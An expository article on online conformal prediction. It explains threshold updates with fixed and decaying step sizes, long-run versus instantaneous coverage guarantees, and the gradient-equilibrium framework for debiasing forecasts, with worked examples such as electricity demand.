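# Anastasios Angelopoulos on online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes and gradient equilibrium

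## Prediction sets for data that arrive one at a time

Online conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a margin of error around a model's predictions as data arrive. After each observation, the method widens or narrows the margin so that over time it contains the true answer about as often as the user wants. The methods suit series that drift, such as electricity demand, share prices and epidemics, because their basic guarantee holds even when the future does not resemble the past.

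Anastasios Angelopoulos worked on these methods during his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Michael I. Jordan and Jitendra Malik advised him, according to Endeavor Greece's profile *Anastasios Angelopoulos*. He is now co-founder and chief executive of Arena, which grew out of a Berkeley laboratory and runs a public leaderboard of AI models, according to the company's *Shape how the world trusts AI*. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) let the corrections shrink over time. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) applies the same kind of correction to problems other than prediction sets, such as removing bias from forecasts.

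### Scores and thresholds

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a method gives before the true answer is known. The set should contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the share of misses they will accept. The target coverage is then 1 − α, or 90% when α = 0.1. The set is usually a range for a numerical forecast and a list of labels for an image classifier.

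Suppose a grid operator forecasts that demand at noon tomorrow will be 8.0 gigawatts. The score is large when the forecast disagrees with the true answer, and the simplest choice is the absolute error. If demand turns out to be 8.3 gigawatts, the score is 0.3. The prediction set for round t contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold q_t, so a threshold of 0.50 gives a set from 7.5 to 8.5 gigawatts. In their 2024 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues use this score on electricity demand in New South Wales.

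The coverage guarantees depend on the choice of the threshold q_t and hold for any forecasting model, good or poor. A poor model makes larger errors, so it needs a higher threshold and its prediction sets are wider.

### Taking a quantile of past scores

Ordinary conformal prediction chooses the threshold using past data. In its most common form, the user sets aside some data that were not used to fit the model, computes their scores, and sets the threshold at roughly the 1 − α quantile, the value that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed.

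Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain why this works with an argument about ranks. The argument assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the data points is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d. data) are exchangeable. Suppose the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 past scores. Tomorrow's score brings the total to 100, and under exchangeability it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability 90/100, whatever the shape of the distribution.

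When a stream of data is exchangeable, the user can repeat the procedure at every step, adding each new point to the pool. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that each set then has the right coverage and, more surprisingly, that misses at different times are independent.

Drift invalidates the first step of the rank argument. Suppose past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gigawatt, so the threshold is near 0.9. If a heatwave then spreads the errors evenly between 0 and 2 gigawatts, the old threshold covers only 45% of outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that even a minor shift makes the data non-exchangeable and voids the standard guarantee.

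Gibbs and Candès found such failures in forecasts of stock-market volatility. Although they recomputed the quantile from the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years, coverage over two-year windows still moved far from the 90% target. The ordinary method failed for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main chart from twelve because those four showed the failure clearly, so the chart is good evidence that drift can break the method but does not show how often this happens.

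Choosing the quantile more carefully would not restore the guarantee in general. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that without assumptions about the sequence, only an infinitely wide set is sure to cover the value at a given time. The next value might lie outside any finite range. A method can still achieve the right coverage rate on average over time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) makes the same distinction between calibration at every time, which requires assumptions about the data, and average coverage, a weaker goal for users who will not make those assumptions.

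### The online update

The online method drops the quantile calculation and treats the threshold as a dial. After each round it applies one rule:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(miss_t − α)

Here miss_t is 1 if the true answer fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The step size η_t, which many papers call the learning rate, is a positive number that controls how far the threshold moves.

Let α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and q = 0.50. A miss adds 0.05 × 0.9 and moves the threshold to 0.545. A hit subtracts 0.05 × 0.1 and moves it to 0.495. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold can hover around one value only if about one round in ten is a miss. If misses come more often than that, the threshold climbs until the sets are wide enough, and if they come less often it sinks. Three rounds of the grid operator's forecasts might go like this, with all quantities in gigawatts:

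| Round | Forecast | Threshold | Prediction set | Actual demand | Score | Outcome | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.500 | 7.500 to 8.500 | 8.70 | 0.70 | miss | 0.545 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 0.545 | 7.655 to 8.745 | 8.10 | 0.10 | hit | 0.540 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.540 | 7.360 to 8.440 | 8.42 | 0.52 | hit | 0.535 |

The original threshold of 0.50 would have missed in the third round as well.

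The rule looks improvised, but it is gradient descent, the standard procedure of moving a parameter a little way downhill on a loss. The loss in question is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, which charges different rates for setting the threshold too low and too high. For a score s and α = 0.1 it is

- 0.9 × (s − q) if s is above q,
- 0.1 × (q − s) if s is at or below q.

To see why this loss picks out a quantile, imagine raising q by a hair over a long list of scores. Every score above q now costs 0.9 of a hair less and every score below it costs 0.1 of a hair more. The two effects balance when nine times as many scores lie below q as above it, which is the 90% quantile. The slope of the loss in q is −0.9 after a miss and +0.1 after a hit, or α − miss_t in both cases. Gradient descent subtracts η_t times the slope, and that gives back the update rule exactly. (Where s equals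 q the loss has a kink and no single slope; the rule counts the round as a hit.)

With this loss, the size of a miss does not affect the correction, so demand of 8.51 gigawatts and demand of 12 gigawatts both raise the threshold by 0.045. A single freak value therefore moves the threshold only slightly, but after a real jump in the errors the threshold has to climb one small step at a time. The average slope of the loss over all rounds equals α minus the share of misses, so an average slope of zero means exactly the target coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues start from this observation in their 2025 paper on gradient equilibrium.

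### From a moving level to a moving threshold

Gibbs and Candès began this line of work with a slightly different dial. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, still takes a quantile of past scores, but it adjusts the level of that quantile. It replaces the fixed α by a working level α_t and updates it with a fixed step γ:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

They used γ = 0.005. If the working level is 0.1, a hit raises it to 0.1005. A miss lowers it to 0.0955, so the next set uses the 90.45% quantile.

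Their proof of coverage takes a few lines. If α_t falls below 0, the method issues the set of all answers, which cannot miss, and the level goes back up. If α_t rises above 1, the set is empty and the level comes back down. So α_t always stays within γ of the interval from 0 to 1. Because α_t is also the running total of all the corrections so far, the average correction must tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and the share of misses must tend to α. With their settings, the gap between the share of misses and α after T rounds is at most 181/T. That allows an error of 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee becomes useful only slowly. In the stock data the method did much better than the bound requires, and its local coverage varied no more than would be expected from independent trials with a 10% chance of a miss.

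The infinite sets that the proof relies on can also occur in practice. It takes 23 misses in a row to push the level from 0.1 to below zero at γ = 0.005, but two at γ = 0.1.

Later methods adjusted the threshold directly, on the scale of the scores. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), by Aadyot Bhatnagar and colleagues, was an early example. In the PID paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that adaptive conformal inference is a special case of the threshold rule in which each score is replaced by its quantile level among earlier scores. They compared the two methods on Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. With large steps, both kept coverage very close to 90%, but adaptive conformal inference did so by frequently returning infinite sets, while the threshold rule corrected much more gently.

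The same paper added two terms to the rule, modeling it on the proportional, integral and derivative (PID) controller used in engineering. The plain threshold update is the proportional term. The integral term depends on the sum of all coverage errors so far. Its effect grows steeply as that sum approaches a limit, until the prediction set contains every possible answer, so long-run coverage holds even when the scores have no upper bound. For the derivative term, a second model called the scorecaster tries to predict the next scores so that the threshold can change before misses occur.

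The main example Angelopoulos and his coauthors use is forecasting COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a target of 80% coverage. In one ten-week stretch of the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble forecast missed eight times and the PID version missed three times. Much of that gain probably came from extra information, since the scorecaster learned from cases and deaths in all 50 states, most of which had the same wave at about the same time. Angelopoulos and his coauthors warn that a scorecaster only adds noise and can make the sets worse when the scores have no pattern left to predict.

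### Coverage over the long run and coverage now

All of these guarantees concern long-run coverage, the share of rounds so far in which the prediction set contained the true answer. A user who has to act on today's set cares about instantaneous coverage, the probability, given the past, that the current set contains the next answer. Long-run coverage can be on target even when instantaneous coverage is far from it.

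A method that returns every possible answer in 90% of rounds and no answer in the other 10% attains 90% long-run coverage on any data, without looking at them. Its instantaneous coverage is always 1 or 0, never 0.9. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a version of this method in an appendix and use the quantile loss to show its weakness. Suppose every score equals D/2, where D is the largest possible score. A fixed threshold of D/2 would incur no loss. The trivial method, which switches between thresholds of D and 0, loses 0.09 × D per round on average when α = 0.1, so its total loss keeps growing as it runs.

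This objection is now widely accepted. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" of this kind among its baselines, as a check on the coverage measurements. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) rules out the trick by requiring correct coverage separately for each value of the threshold. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) goes further and treats long-run coverage as inadequate, because it ensures neither reliable coverage at any individual time nor informative sets. That seems right as a criticism of the guarantee taken alone. But coverage at an individual time is a probability, which is undefined unless the user assumes something about how the data are generated.

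The update rule can turn into the trivial method if the steps are too large. Suppose the grid operator's errors are always above 0 and never more than 1 gigawatt, and the threshold starts at 0 with η = 10. The first round is a miss, and the threshold rises to 9 gigawatts. The next nine rounds are certain hits, and the threshold falls by 1 gigawatt after each one until it is back at 0 and the cycle repeats. Long-run coverage is 90%, but the sets carry no information about demand.

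Small steps adapt slowly when the data change. If a change in the weather requires the threshold to rise from 0.50 to 1.40 gigawatts, the rule needs 20 misses in a row to get there at η = 0.05, and 200 at η = 0.005. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. Their analysis favours a step size proportional to the square root of how fast the ideal level is moving, which the user does not know. The PID paper uses a rule of thumb, a tenth of the largest recent score. On steady data, shrinking steps are preferable because they let the threshold settle at the right quantile, but a threshold that has nearly stopped moving cannot adjust quickly when the data change. This leaves open how large the steps should be, and whether they can shrink without losing long-run coverage on an arbitrary sequence.

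## What is proved about decaying step sizes

In their 2024 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the threshold rule has two guarantees under a single schedule of shrinking steps, such as η_t = t^(−0.6). For adversarial sequences, it achieves long-run coverage, assuming only that every score lies between 0 and some maximum B. For i.i.d. data, its instantaneous coverage also approaches 1 − α. They call this combination a "best of both worlds" property.

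### Coverage on any sequence

Theorem 1 applies to positive step sizes that never increase and to a starting threshold between 0 and B. After T rounds, long-run coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

(B + η_1) / (η_T T).

The proof first shows that the threshold stays bounded, for the same reason Gibbs and Candès gave for their working level. A threshold above B guarantees a hit and one below 0 guarantees a miss, and in either case the next update moves the threshold back toward the interval [0, B]. The threshold can therefore overshoot either end by at most one step, so any two thresholds are at most B + η_1 apart.

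The rest of the proof converts misses into movements of the threshold. Rearranging the update rule gives

miss_t − α = (q_{t+1} − q_t) / η_t.

With a fixed step, adding these up over T rounds cancels everything except the first and last thresholds, which leaves (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η. With changing steps, each movement carries a different weight, 1/η_t, and the cancellation fails. Summation by parts, the discrete version of integration by parts, repairs it. Take three rounds with steps 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so that the weights are 1, 2 and 3:

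1(q_2 − q_1) + 2(q_3 − q_2) + 3(q_4 − q_3) = (q_4 − q_1) + (q_4 − q_2) + (q_4 − q_3).

Every bracket on the right is a gap between two thresholds, so its size is at most B + η_1. The bracket containing q_r has weight 1/η_r − 1/η_{r−1} (or 1/η_1 for the first). Because the step sizes never increase, these weights are never negative, and they add up to 1/η_T. The total excess of misses is therefore at most (B + η_1)/η_T, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

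Decay weakens this guarantee. With B = 1 and T = 10,000, a fixed step of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.05/500, or 0.0021. With η_t = t^(−0.6), the last step is about 0.004 and the bound is about 0.050. This second bound takes about 28 million rounds to fall to 0.0021. For steps proportional to t^(−a), the bound shrinks like T^(−(1−a)), so it does not shrink when a = 1.

The loss is real, not an artifact of a loose proof. Suppose coverage has been exactly 90% for 10,000 rounds, and the scores then jump so that the threshold must rise from 0.1 to 1. That rise takes 20 misses at a fixed step of 0.05, as in the earlier weather example, but about 250 under the t^(−0.6) schedule. Those 250 misses lower long-run coverage to about 87.8%. The deviation from 90% is then about 2.2 percentage points, nearly half of what the theorem allows.

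Theorem 2 allows a user who suspects such a shift to enlarge the step again, because it holds for any positive step sizes. It replaces 1/η_T in the bound with the sum of the absolute changes in 1/η_t, starting from zero, and η_1 with the largest step used. If the t^(−0.6) schedule restarts once, halfway through 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 0.050 to about 0.099. Restarting every 1,000 rounds raises it to about 0.24. The bound holds for every data sequence, so resets may depend on the data, and a reset after a false alarm raises the bound no more than a justified one. The bound still tends to zero if resets become rare relative to T and the steps do not shrink too fast.

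### Independent data and a fixed step

With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles, even on i.i.d. data. Proposition 1 assumes such data, a model trained beforehand and a rational α. With probability one, instantaneous coverage is then exactly 0 in infinitely many rounds and exactly 1 in infinitely many others. Proposition 3 lets the model learn as data arrive and drops the condition on α, with the slightly weaker conclusion that coverage repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1.

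Both results depend on runs that occur by chance. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a run of 23 misses raises the threshold above 1 from any starting point, and an endless stream of independent draws eventually produces such a run. If α is rational, the threshold can only take values on a finite grid, so "exactly" can replace "arbitrarily close".

The swing to 0 may take impractically long. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold has to fall from about 0.9 to 0 in steps of 0.005, while misses that push it back up become increasingly likely. Ordinary fluctuation matters more in practice. For this step size, a normal approximation puts the average gap between instantaneous coverage and 90% at about 3.8 percentage points, and the gap does not shrink with time.

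### Why shrinking steps converge

Theorem 3 also assumes i.i.d. data and a pretrained model, but uses decaying step sizes. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum, which holds for steps of t^(−a) with 1/2 < a ≤ 1. If the 1 − α quantile of the scores is unique, the threshold then converges to it with probability one.

Each update to the threshold has a predictable part and a random part that averages zero. The predictable part is η_t times the gap between 1 − α and the current instantaneous coverage, and it always moves the threshold towards the quantile.

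If the steps have an infinite sum, the push can move the threshold any distance. With η_t = 0.1/t², the steps add up to only 0.164, so a threshold that starts at 0 could never pass 0.15, even if every round were a miss. The random part in round t has variance at most η_t²/4, so if the squared steps have a finite sum, the variances do too, and the running sum of the random parts converges. From some round onward, chance can then move the threshold only a tiny distance, and the push determines where it ends up.

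A weaker kind of convergence doesn't require the condition on the squares. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Yu Gui, Rina Foygel Barber and Cong Ma prove that if the scores' density is bounded above and bounded away from zero, the mean squared distance between the threshold and the quantile is of the same order as η_t. This mean squared distance therefore tends to zero even for η_t = t^(−0.4), whose squares sum to infinity.

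Assuming that the quantile is unique rules out flat stretches in the scores' distribution function. If exactly 90% of scores lie below 0.6 and none fall between 0.6 and 0.7, every threshold in that gap gives 90% coverage, and nothing pushes the threshold towards one value. A jump in the distribution function can keep coverage from converging even when the threshold does. Suppose 85% of scores are at most 0.4 and another 10% equal exactly 0.5. The threshold converges to 0.5, but instantaneous coverage is 85% just below that point and 95% at it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume a continuous score distribution when they conclude that coverage converges to 1 − α.

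Theorem 4 extends the result to a model trained online. The distribution of the model's scores must converge, but the model need not become accurate. If an operator alternated forever between two forecasting models whose errors have 90% quantiles of 0.3 and 0.6, a threshold with vanishing steps could not keep moving between those two values.

Proposition 2 bounds how fast the threshold approaches the quantile in the pretrained case. If the score density is at least some positive constant near the quantile and the steps are proportional to t^(−1/2−ε), with ε between 0 and 1/2, the expected squared distance from the quantile is at most a constant times t^(−1/2−ε). With steps proportional to t^(−0.6), the typical distance shrinks like t^(−0.3), so halving it takes about ten times as many rounds. For the ordinary quantile of past scores, halving the distance takes only four times as many.

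### How good is "best of both worlds"?

Gui, Barber and Ma ask how well any method could do at both tasks. They require the long-run coverage error on every sequence to be at most κT^(−β) after T rounds, for every T, where β ranges from 0 to 1 and a larger β is stricter. By Theorem 1, steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)) meet this requirement, so the t^(−0.6) schedule meets it with β = 0.4 and a fixed step with β = 1.

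They then measure performance on i.i.d. data by the cumulative instantaneous error, which is the expected gap between instantaneous coverage and 1 − α, summed over all rounds. Split conformal prediction, which uses the ordinary quantile of past scores from a pretrained model, keeps this total below 3√T. No method can improve on the order √T for all continuous score distributions, because the quantile has to be learned from data. But split conformal prediction has no coverage guarantee on adversarial sequences.

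Adding such a guarantee does not worsen the rate for β up to 1/2. For larger β, an error of order T^β is unavoidable, even for a method that knows the distribution, because perfectly calibrated sets still miss at random. With α = 0.1, the number of misses in 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 30. For κ = 2, the requirement allows an excess of about 500 misses at β = 0.4, which would almost never be exceeded by chance. It allows about 32 at β = 0.7 and only 2 at β = 1, so the method has to depart from correct coverage repeatedly to stay within the limit.

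Truncated split conformal prediction attains these best possible rates. It uses the ordinary split conformal set unless the next outcome could break the limit. In that case, it outputs the set of all answers if a miss would break the limit, and the empty set if a hit would. For β below 1/2, the expected number of rounds in which it replaces the ordinary set this way is finite even if the method runs forever.

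The threshold rule with decaying steps does worse. For score densities with positive lower and finite upper limits, its cumulative error is of order T^((1+β)/2):

| Step size | β | Long-run coverage error, any sequence | Cumulative instantaneous error, i.i.d. data | Best possible order for the same β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 1 | T^(−1) | T | T |
| t^(−0.4) | 0.6 | T^(−0.6) | T^0.8 | T^0.6 |
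| t^(−0.6) | 0.4 | T^(−0.4) | T^0.7 | T^0.5 |
| t^(−0.8) | 0.2 | T^(−0.2) | T^0.6 | T^0.5 |

The first row shows that any method whose long-run error shrinks as fast as 1/T must have instantaneous coverage that keeps missing its target. The oscillation under fixed steps is therefore a consequence of their very tight long-run guarantee. The other rows show that the 2024 claim holds for limits but not for rates. Both errors vanish on average, but another method reaches the same long-run guarantee with a smaller instantaneous error.

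The difference in error between step sizes of t^(−0.6) and split conformal prediction is small compared with the gain over a fixed step. For evenly spread scores after 10,000 rounds, the earlier normal approximation gives an average instantaneous error of about 1.1 percentage points for t^(−0.6), 0.24 for split conformal prediction, and 3.8 for a fixed step of 0.05.

Gui, Barber and Ma checked their rates in a simulation with 500 runs of 250,000 rounds each. They drew outcomes around a sine curve, with noise that varied with the input, and used a score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The target was 90% coverage, so the ideal threshold was 0.9. In the first test, with κ = 0.5, truncation changed almost nothing at β = 0.3, but the error it added grew roughly like √T at β = 0.5 and like T^0.7 at β = 0.7. The second test compared truncation with decaying steps under the same guarantee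 (κ = 2). The decaying steps accumulated error faster at all three values of β, even though their threshold started at the ideal value. The simulation supports the predicted rates, but it cannot show which method is better on a real series, because its data were i.i.d. and its score used the true curve.

The ranking could well reverse after a lasting shift. Suppose the heatwave from the earlier example arrives after 10,000 rounds and doubles the range of the grid operator's errors to 2 gigawatts. Split conformal prediction still pools all the old errors, and 2,000 rounds later its sets cover only about 49% of outcomes. With β = 0.4 and κ = 3, the excess of misses reaches the limit at about that time, and most sets must then contain every possible answer. Over the same 2,000 rounds, the threshold rule with t^(−0.6) steps moves on average about 98% of the way to the new quantile.

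*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a stricter, one-sided rule under which the number of misses by any time t may not exceed αt. With α = 0.1, the first nine sets must all contain the answer. Liu measures the extra set size this rule requires, again for i.i.d. data with a known distribution. The smallest possible total is of order log T if the finishing time is fixed in advance. It rises to T^(1/3) for the worst expected total at any time up to T, and to √T if the worst time is picked in hindsight. These totals are far below the order T in the first row of the table, partly because Liu lets small sets offset large ones, whereas Gui, Barber and Ma count every departure from the target coverage.

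### Dependent and drifting data

Real series are rarely independent, and the 2024 paper left stationary time series to future work. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (2025), Areces, Mohri and colleagues replace the single threshold with a linear formula, such as a weighted sum of recent scores plus a constant, and learn the weights by gradient descent on the quantile loss. Long-run coverage still holds on any bounded sequence. Coverage given the past also converges to 1 − α under the same two conditions on the steps, provided that the true quantile of the next score given the past is a fixed linear function of the chosen data and the score densities are well behaved near that quantile.

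Areces and colleagues prove that when the linear formula is wrong but the dependence between distant rounds fades, coverage converges to that of the best formula available. A single threshold is limited in the same way. Suppose one day in four follows a bad forecast and tends to have large errors. A threshold could cover 95% of outcomes on the other days and 75% on these, averaging exactly 90%, and smaller steps would not close this gap. Steps close to 1/t converge fastest but make the long-run bound useless, which is the same trade-off as before.

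Coverage can also go wrong when a user acts on only some of the sets. In a problem with two labels, a set holding both cannot miss. If half the sets hold both labels, the other half hold one, and 10% of all sets miss, then the single-label sets miss 20% of the time. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, update the threshold only in the selected rounds and shrink the steps according to the number of selections so far. They prove a long-run guarantee for the selected rounds on any sequence. They also prove explicit rates for instantaneous error on i.i.d. data and in a stationary autoregressive model, where each outcome depends on earlier ones.

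None of these convergence results covers a distribution that keeps changing. Jiadong Liang, Zhimei Ren and Yuxin Chen study that case in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, and they describe the 2024 i.i.d. results as asymptotic and hard to extend to drift. They are right about the difficulty of extending them, but Proposition 2 is not asymptotic, since it holds at every t. For independent data whose score distribution changes abruptly N times, they prove that any method choosing thresholds from past scores can have a cumulative instantaneous error of order √((N + 1)T), which is twice as large with three changes as with none.

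Their own method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when the model is pretrained. It holds the threshold fixed over blocks of 3, 9, 27 and more rounds, setting it in each block to the quantile from the previous one. If hits over any recent stretch of the current block are too frequent or too rare to be due to chance, the method restarts with short blocks. A decaying schedule has no such check unless the user adds resets. For that reason, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), a study of cell-type labelling, treats decaying steps as a more stable option but not a generally better one, and uses fixed steps in its main experiments.

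Liang, Ren and Chen do not guarantee long-run coverage on adversarial sequences. Gui, Barber and Ma say it is an open problem how to provide that guarantee along with informative sets and accurate instantaneous coverage under drift.

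## What is proved about gradient equilibrium

The proof of long-run coverage needs only gradient steps and a threshold that stays bounded, so the same argument works for other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this argument into a general condition in their 2025 paper.

Let θ_t be the parameter a method uses in round t, either a single number or a list of numbers. Let g_t be the gradient of that round's loss at θ_t, meaning its slope in each coordinate. The sequence of parameters is in gradient equilibrium if

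(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T) / T → 0 as T grows.

What this means in practice depends on the loss:

| Loss | Gradient | Meaning of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| squared loss, ½(y − θ)² | θ − y | predictions equal outcomes on average |
| quantile loss | α − miss | the share of misses tends to α |
| generalised linear model loss | (predicted mean − outcome) × features | errors are uncorrelated with the features |

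Generalised linear models include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. If temperature is a feature and the grid operator's forecasts are too low on hot days, the products of error and temperature do not average to zero. Gradient equilibrium rules out this pattern for every feature the user includes. Groupwise debiasing and Elo ratings are special cases.

Gradient equilibrium requires the average gradient to approach zero, which can happen even when the individual gradients don't. The slopes of the quantile loss, for example, never shrink, but they can cancel over time.

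### Fixed steps and simple debiasing

Gradient descent with a fixed step sets θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t. As with the threshold, adding up the steps leaves only the first and last parameters:

average gradient = (θ_1 − θ_{T+1}) / (ηT).

This is Proposition 4 of the 2025 paper. It holds for any data and any loss with a gradient, convex or not. Equilibrium therefore holds exactly when the parameter grows more slowly than T (Proposition 5).

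The simplest new use is debiasing, which adds a correction θ_t to each forecast f_t. The correction starts at 0, and after each outcome y_t the method applies

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(f_t + θ_t − y_t).

Suppose the forecast is always 10, the outcome is always 12 and η = 0.5:

| Round | Correction | Adjusted forecast | Error | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | −1 | −1.5 |
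| 3 | 1.5 | 11.5 | −0.5 | −1.17 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 11.75 | −0.25 | −0.94 |

The correction approaches 2, so by the identity the size of the average error approaches 2/(0.5T), or 4/T. (In the introduction to their preprint, Angelopoulos and colleagues left θ_t out of the brackets. That formula would add 1 to the correction in every round forever. The journal version has the right one.)

The 4/T bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, constant or not, as long as the raw errors, y_t − f_t, are never larger than 2 in size. With η = 0.5, each new correction is the average of the old correction and the latest raw error. The correction therefore stays between −2 and 2, which keeps the average error to at most 4/T.

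Larger steps remove bias faster, but a step that is too large can keep the average error from shrinking to zero. With η = 2 and raw errors that alternate between 2 and −2, the correction takes the values 0, 4, −8, 12, −16, and its size keeps growing in proportion to T. The average error after correction has size 2, although the original forecast was unbiased. For squared loss, the guarantee in the 2025 paper (Corollary 11) covers only steps below 2.

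### When the parameter stays under control

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduce restorative losses to show that the parameter θ grows slowly enough. A loss is restorative if, whenever θ is more than some distance h from the origin, the inner product of θ and the gradient g is at least zero, so a small step down the gradient does not take θ further out. The quantile loss is restorative when scores are bounded.

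With one parameter, this is enough for gradient equilibrium. If no gradient is larger than L, the parameter never gets further from the origin than its starting distance or h, whichever is larger, plus ηL (Proposition 6). The average gradient then shrinks like 1/T. It still goes to zero if h grows with time, as long as h grows more slowly than T. For instance, if the largest score so far grows like √T, a fixed step still gives long-run coverage, with an error of order 1/√T.

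With two or more parameters, the gradient can be at a right angle to θ. Suppose it always is, and always has length L. By Pythagoras, each step then adds η²L² to the squared distance from the origin, so if θ starts at the origin, it spirals outwards and is ηL√T away after T rounds. By the identity, the average gradient has length L/√T. After 10,000 rounds that is 1% of L, whereas a bounded θ would give an error of order 1/10,000. Proposition 7 proves that for restorative losses with bounded gradients and constant h, the average gradient is at most of order 1/√T. Proposition 8 recovers the 1/T rate when the inner product of the gradient with θ is at least ηL²/2, which is enough to offset the outward drift.

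Some common losses are not restorative. In logistic regression with outcomes of 0 or 1, an outcome of 1 always pushes the predicted probability up, however close to 1 it already is. In linear regression with several features, each round gives information about only one direction. For example, if θ = (1, 100), the features are (1, 0) and the outcome is 2, then the prediction of 1 is too low. The update raises the first coordinate, which moves θ slightly further from the origin even though it is already far away.

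This outward push is limited. For squared loss, the inner product of g and θ is never below −y²/4, so a small penalty on large parameters can outweigh the push. A ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² adds λ‖θ‖² to the inner product. With λ = 0.01 and outcomes no larger than 2 in size, the total is positive whenever ‖θ‖ exceeds 10. For logistic losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, because it keeps the gradients bounded.

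Adding a penalty can leave some bias in the original loss, because the method balances the gradients of the penalised loss instead. With a lasso penalty and d parameters, the remaining average gradient can be as large as λ√d. Over T rounds, setting λ to 1/√T for the lasso, or 1/T for ridge, reduces the total error to order 1/√T (Propositions 18 and 21), but the user then has to know T in advance.

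### Forecasts that must stay in order

Some parameters must satisfy constraints. For example, a health agency may want forecasts of the 50%, 60% and 90% quantiles of next week's deaths, and the 60% forecast must not be below the 50% one. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, ran a separate threshold rule for each level on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. On average, some of the quantiles were out of order in 87% of time steps.

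Sorting the forecasts before release does not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies to the numbers that each rule produced, and sorting replaces many of them. Ding and colleagues prove that sorting can leave coverage permanently wrong at one or more levels, whatever the step size.

Their method keeps a hidden forecast for each level, publishes the closest forecasts that are in order, and then updates the hidden forecasts according to whether the published ones covered the outcome. Suppose the hidden 50% and 60% forecasts are 10.2 and 10.0. The method publishes 10.1 for both. If the outcome is above 10.1, the hidden forecasts rise by 0.5η and 0.6η. If it is below 10.1, they fall by 0.5η and 0.4η. In both cases the 60% forecast rises by 0.1η relative to the 50% forecast, so the two move back towards the right order. Ding and colleagues call the general form of this property inward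 flow, and they prove that it is enough for gradient equilibrium under constraints.

Ding and colleagues' result is stronger than the constrained version in the 2025 paper, which lets a push against the boundary offset the average gradient. Suppose the user caps the threshold at 0.4 gigawatts, but 90% coverage requires 0.6. The threshold stays near the cap and coverage stays below 90% forever, yet the sequence is in constrained equilibrium. Under Ding and colleagues' result, the average gradient itself must go to zero, so every level reaches its target coverage.

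### Equilibrium and regret

Researchers in online learning usually judge a method by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single parameter chosen in hindsight. A method has "no regret" if its regret per round tends to zero or below. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that having no regret neither implies gradient equilibrium nor follows from it.

Zero regret does not guarantee gradient equilibrium, because predictions can have zero regret and still be biased. If the outcomes repeat −1, −1, 2, the best fixed prediction is their mean, 0, with a mean squared error of 2. Predictions that repeat −1, −1, 4.449 have the same mean squared error, because they are exact twice and then miss by 2.449. Their regret is therefore zero at the end of every cycle, but their average is 0.816 while the outcomes average 0. Proposition 3 gives a similar construction for any sequence of outcomes,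 in which adding the sequence's standard deviation s to each outcome yields predictions with zero regret and a bias of s. A forecaster would have to know the outcomes to make such predictions, so the result does not show that practical no-regret methods are badly biased.

Gradient equilibrium does not imply low regret. Suppose the loss is |θ| in every round and the parameter alternates between 1 and −1. The slopes alternate between +1 and −1 and cancel, but the loss is 1 in every round, when θ = 0 would have made it 0. A fixed step size η causes a milder version of the same problem. In a simulation with independent standard normal outcomes and η = 0.2, the average bias went to zero, but the regret per round did not. Debiasing a forecast that has no bias makes it less accurate because the prediction keeps moving. In the long run, this movement raises the mean squared error by η/(2 − η) of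 the noise variance, which is 11% for η = 0.2 and 33% for η = 0.5.

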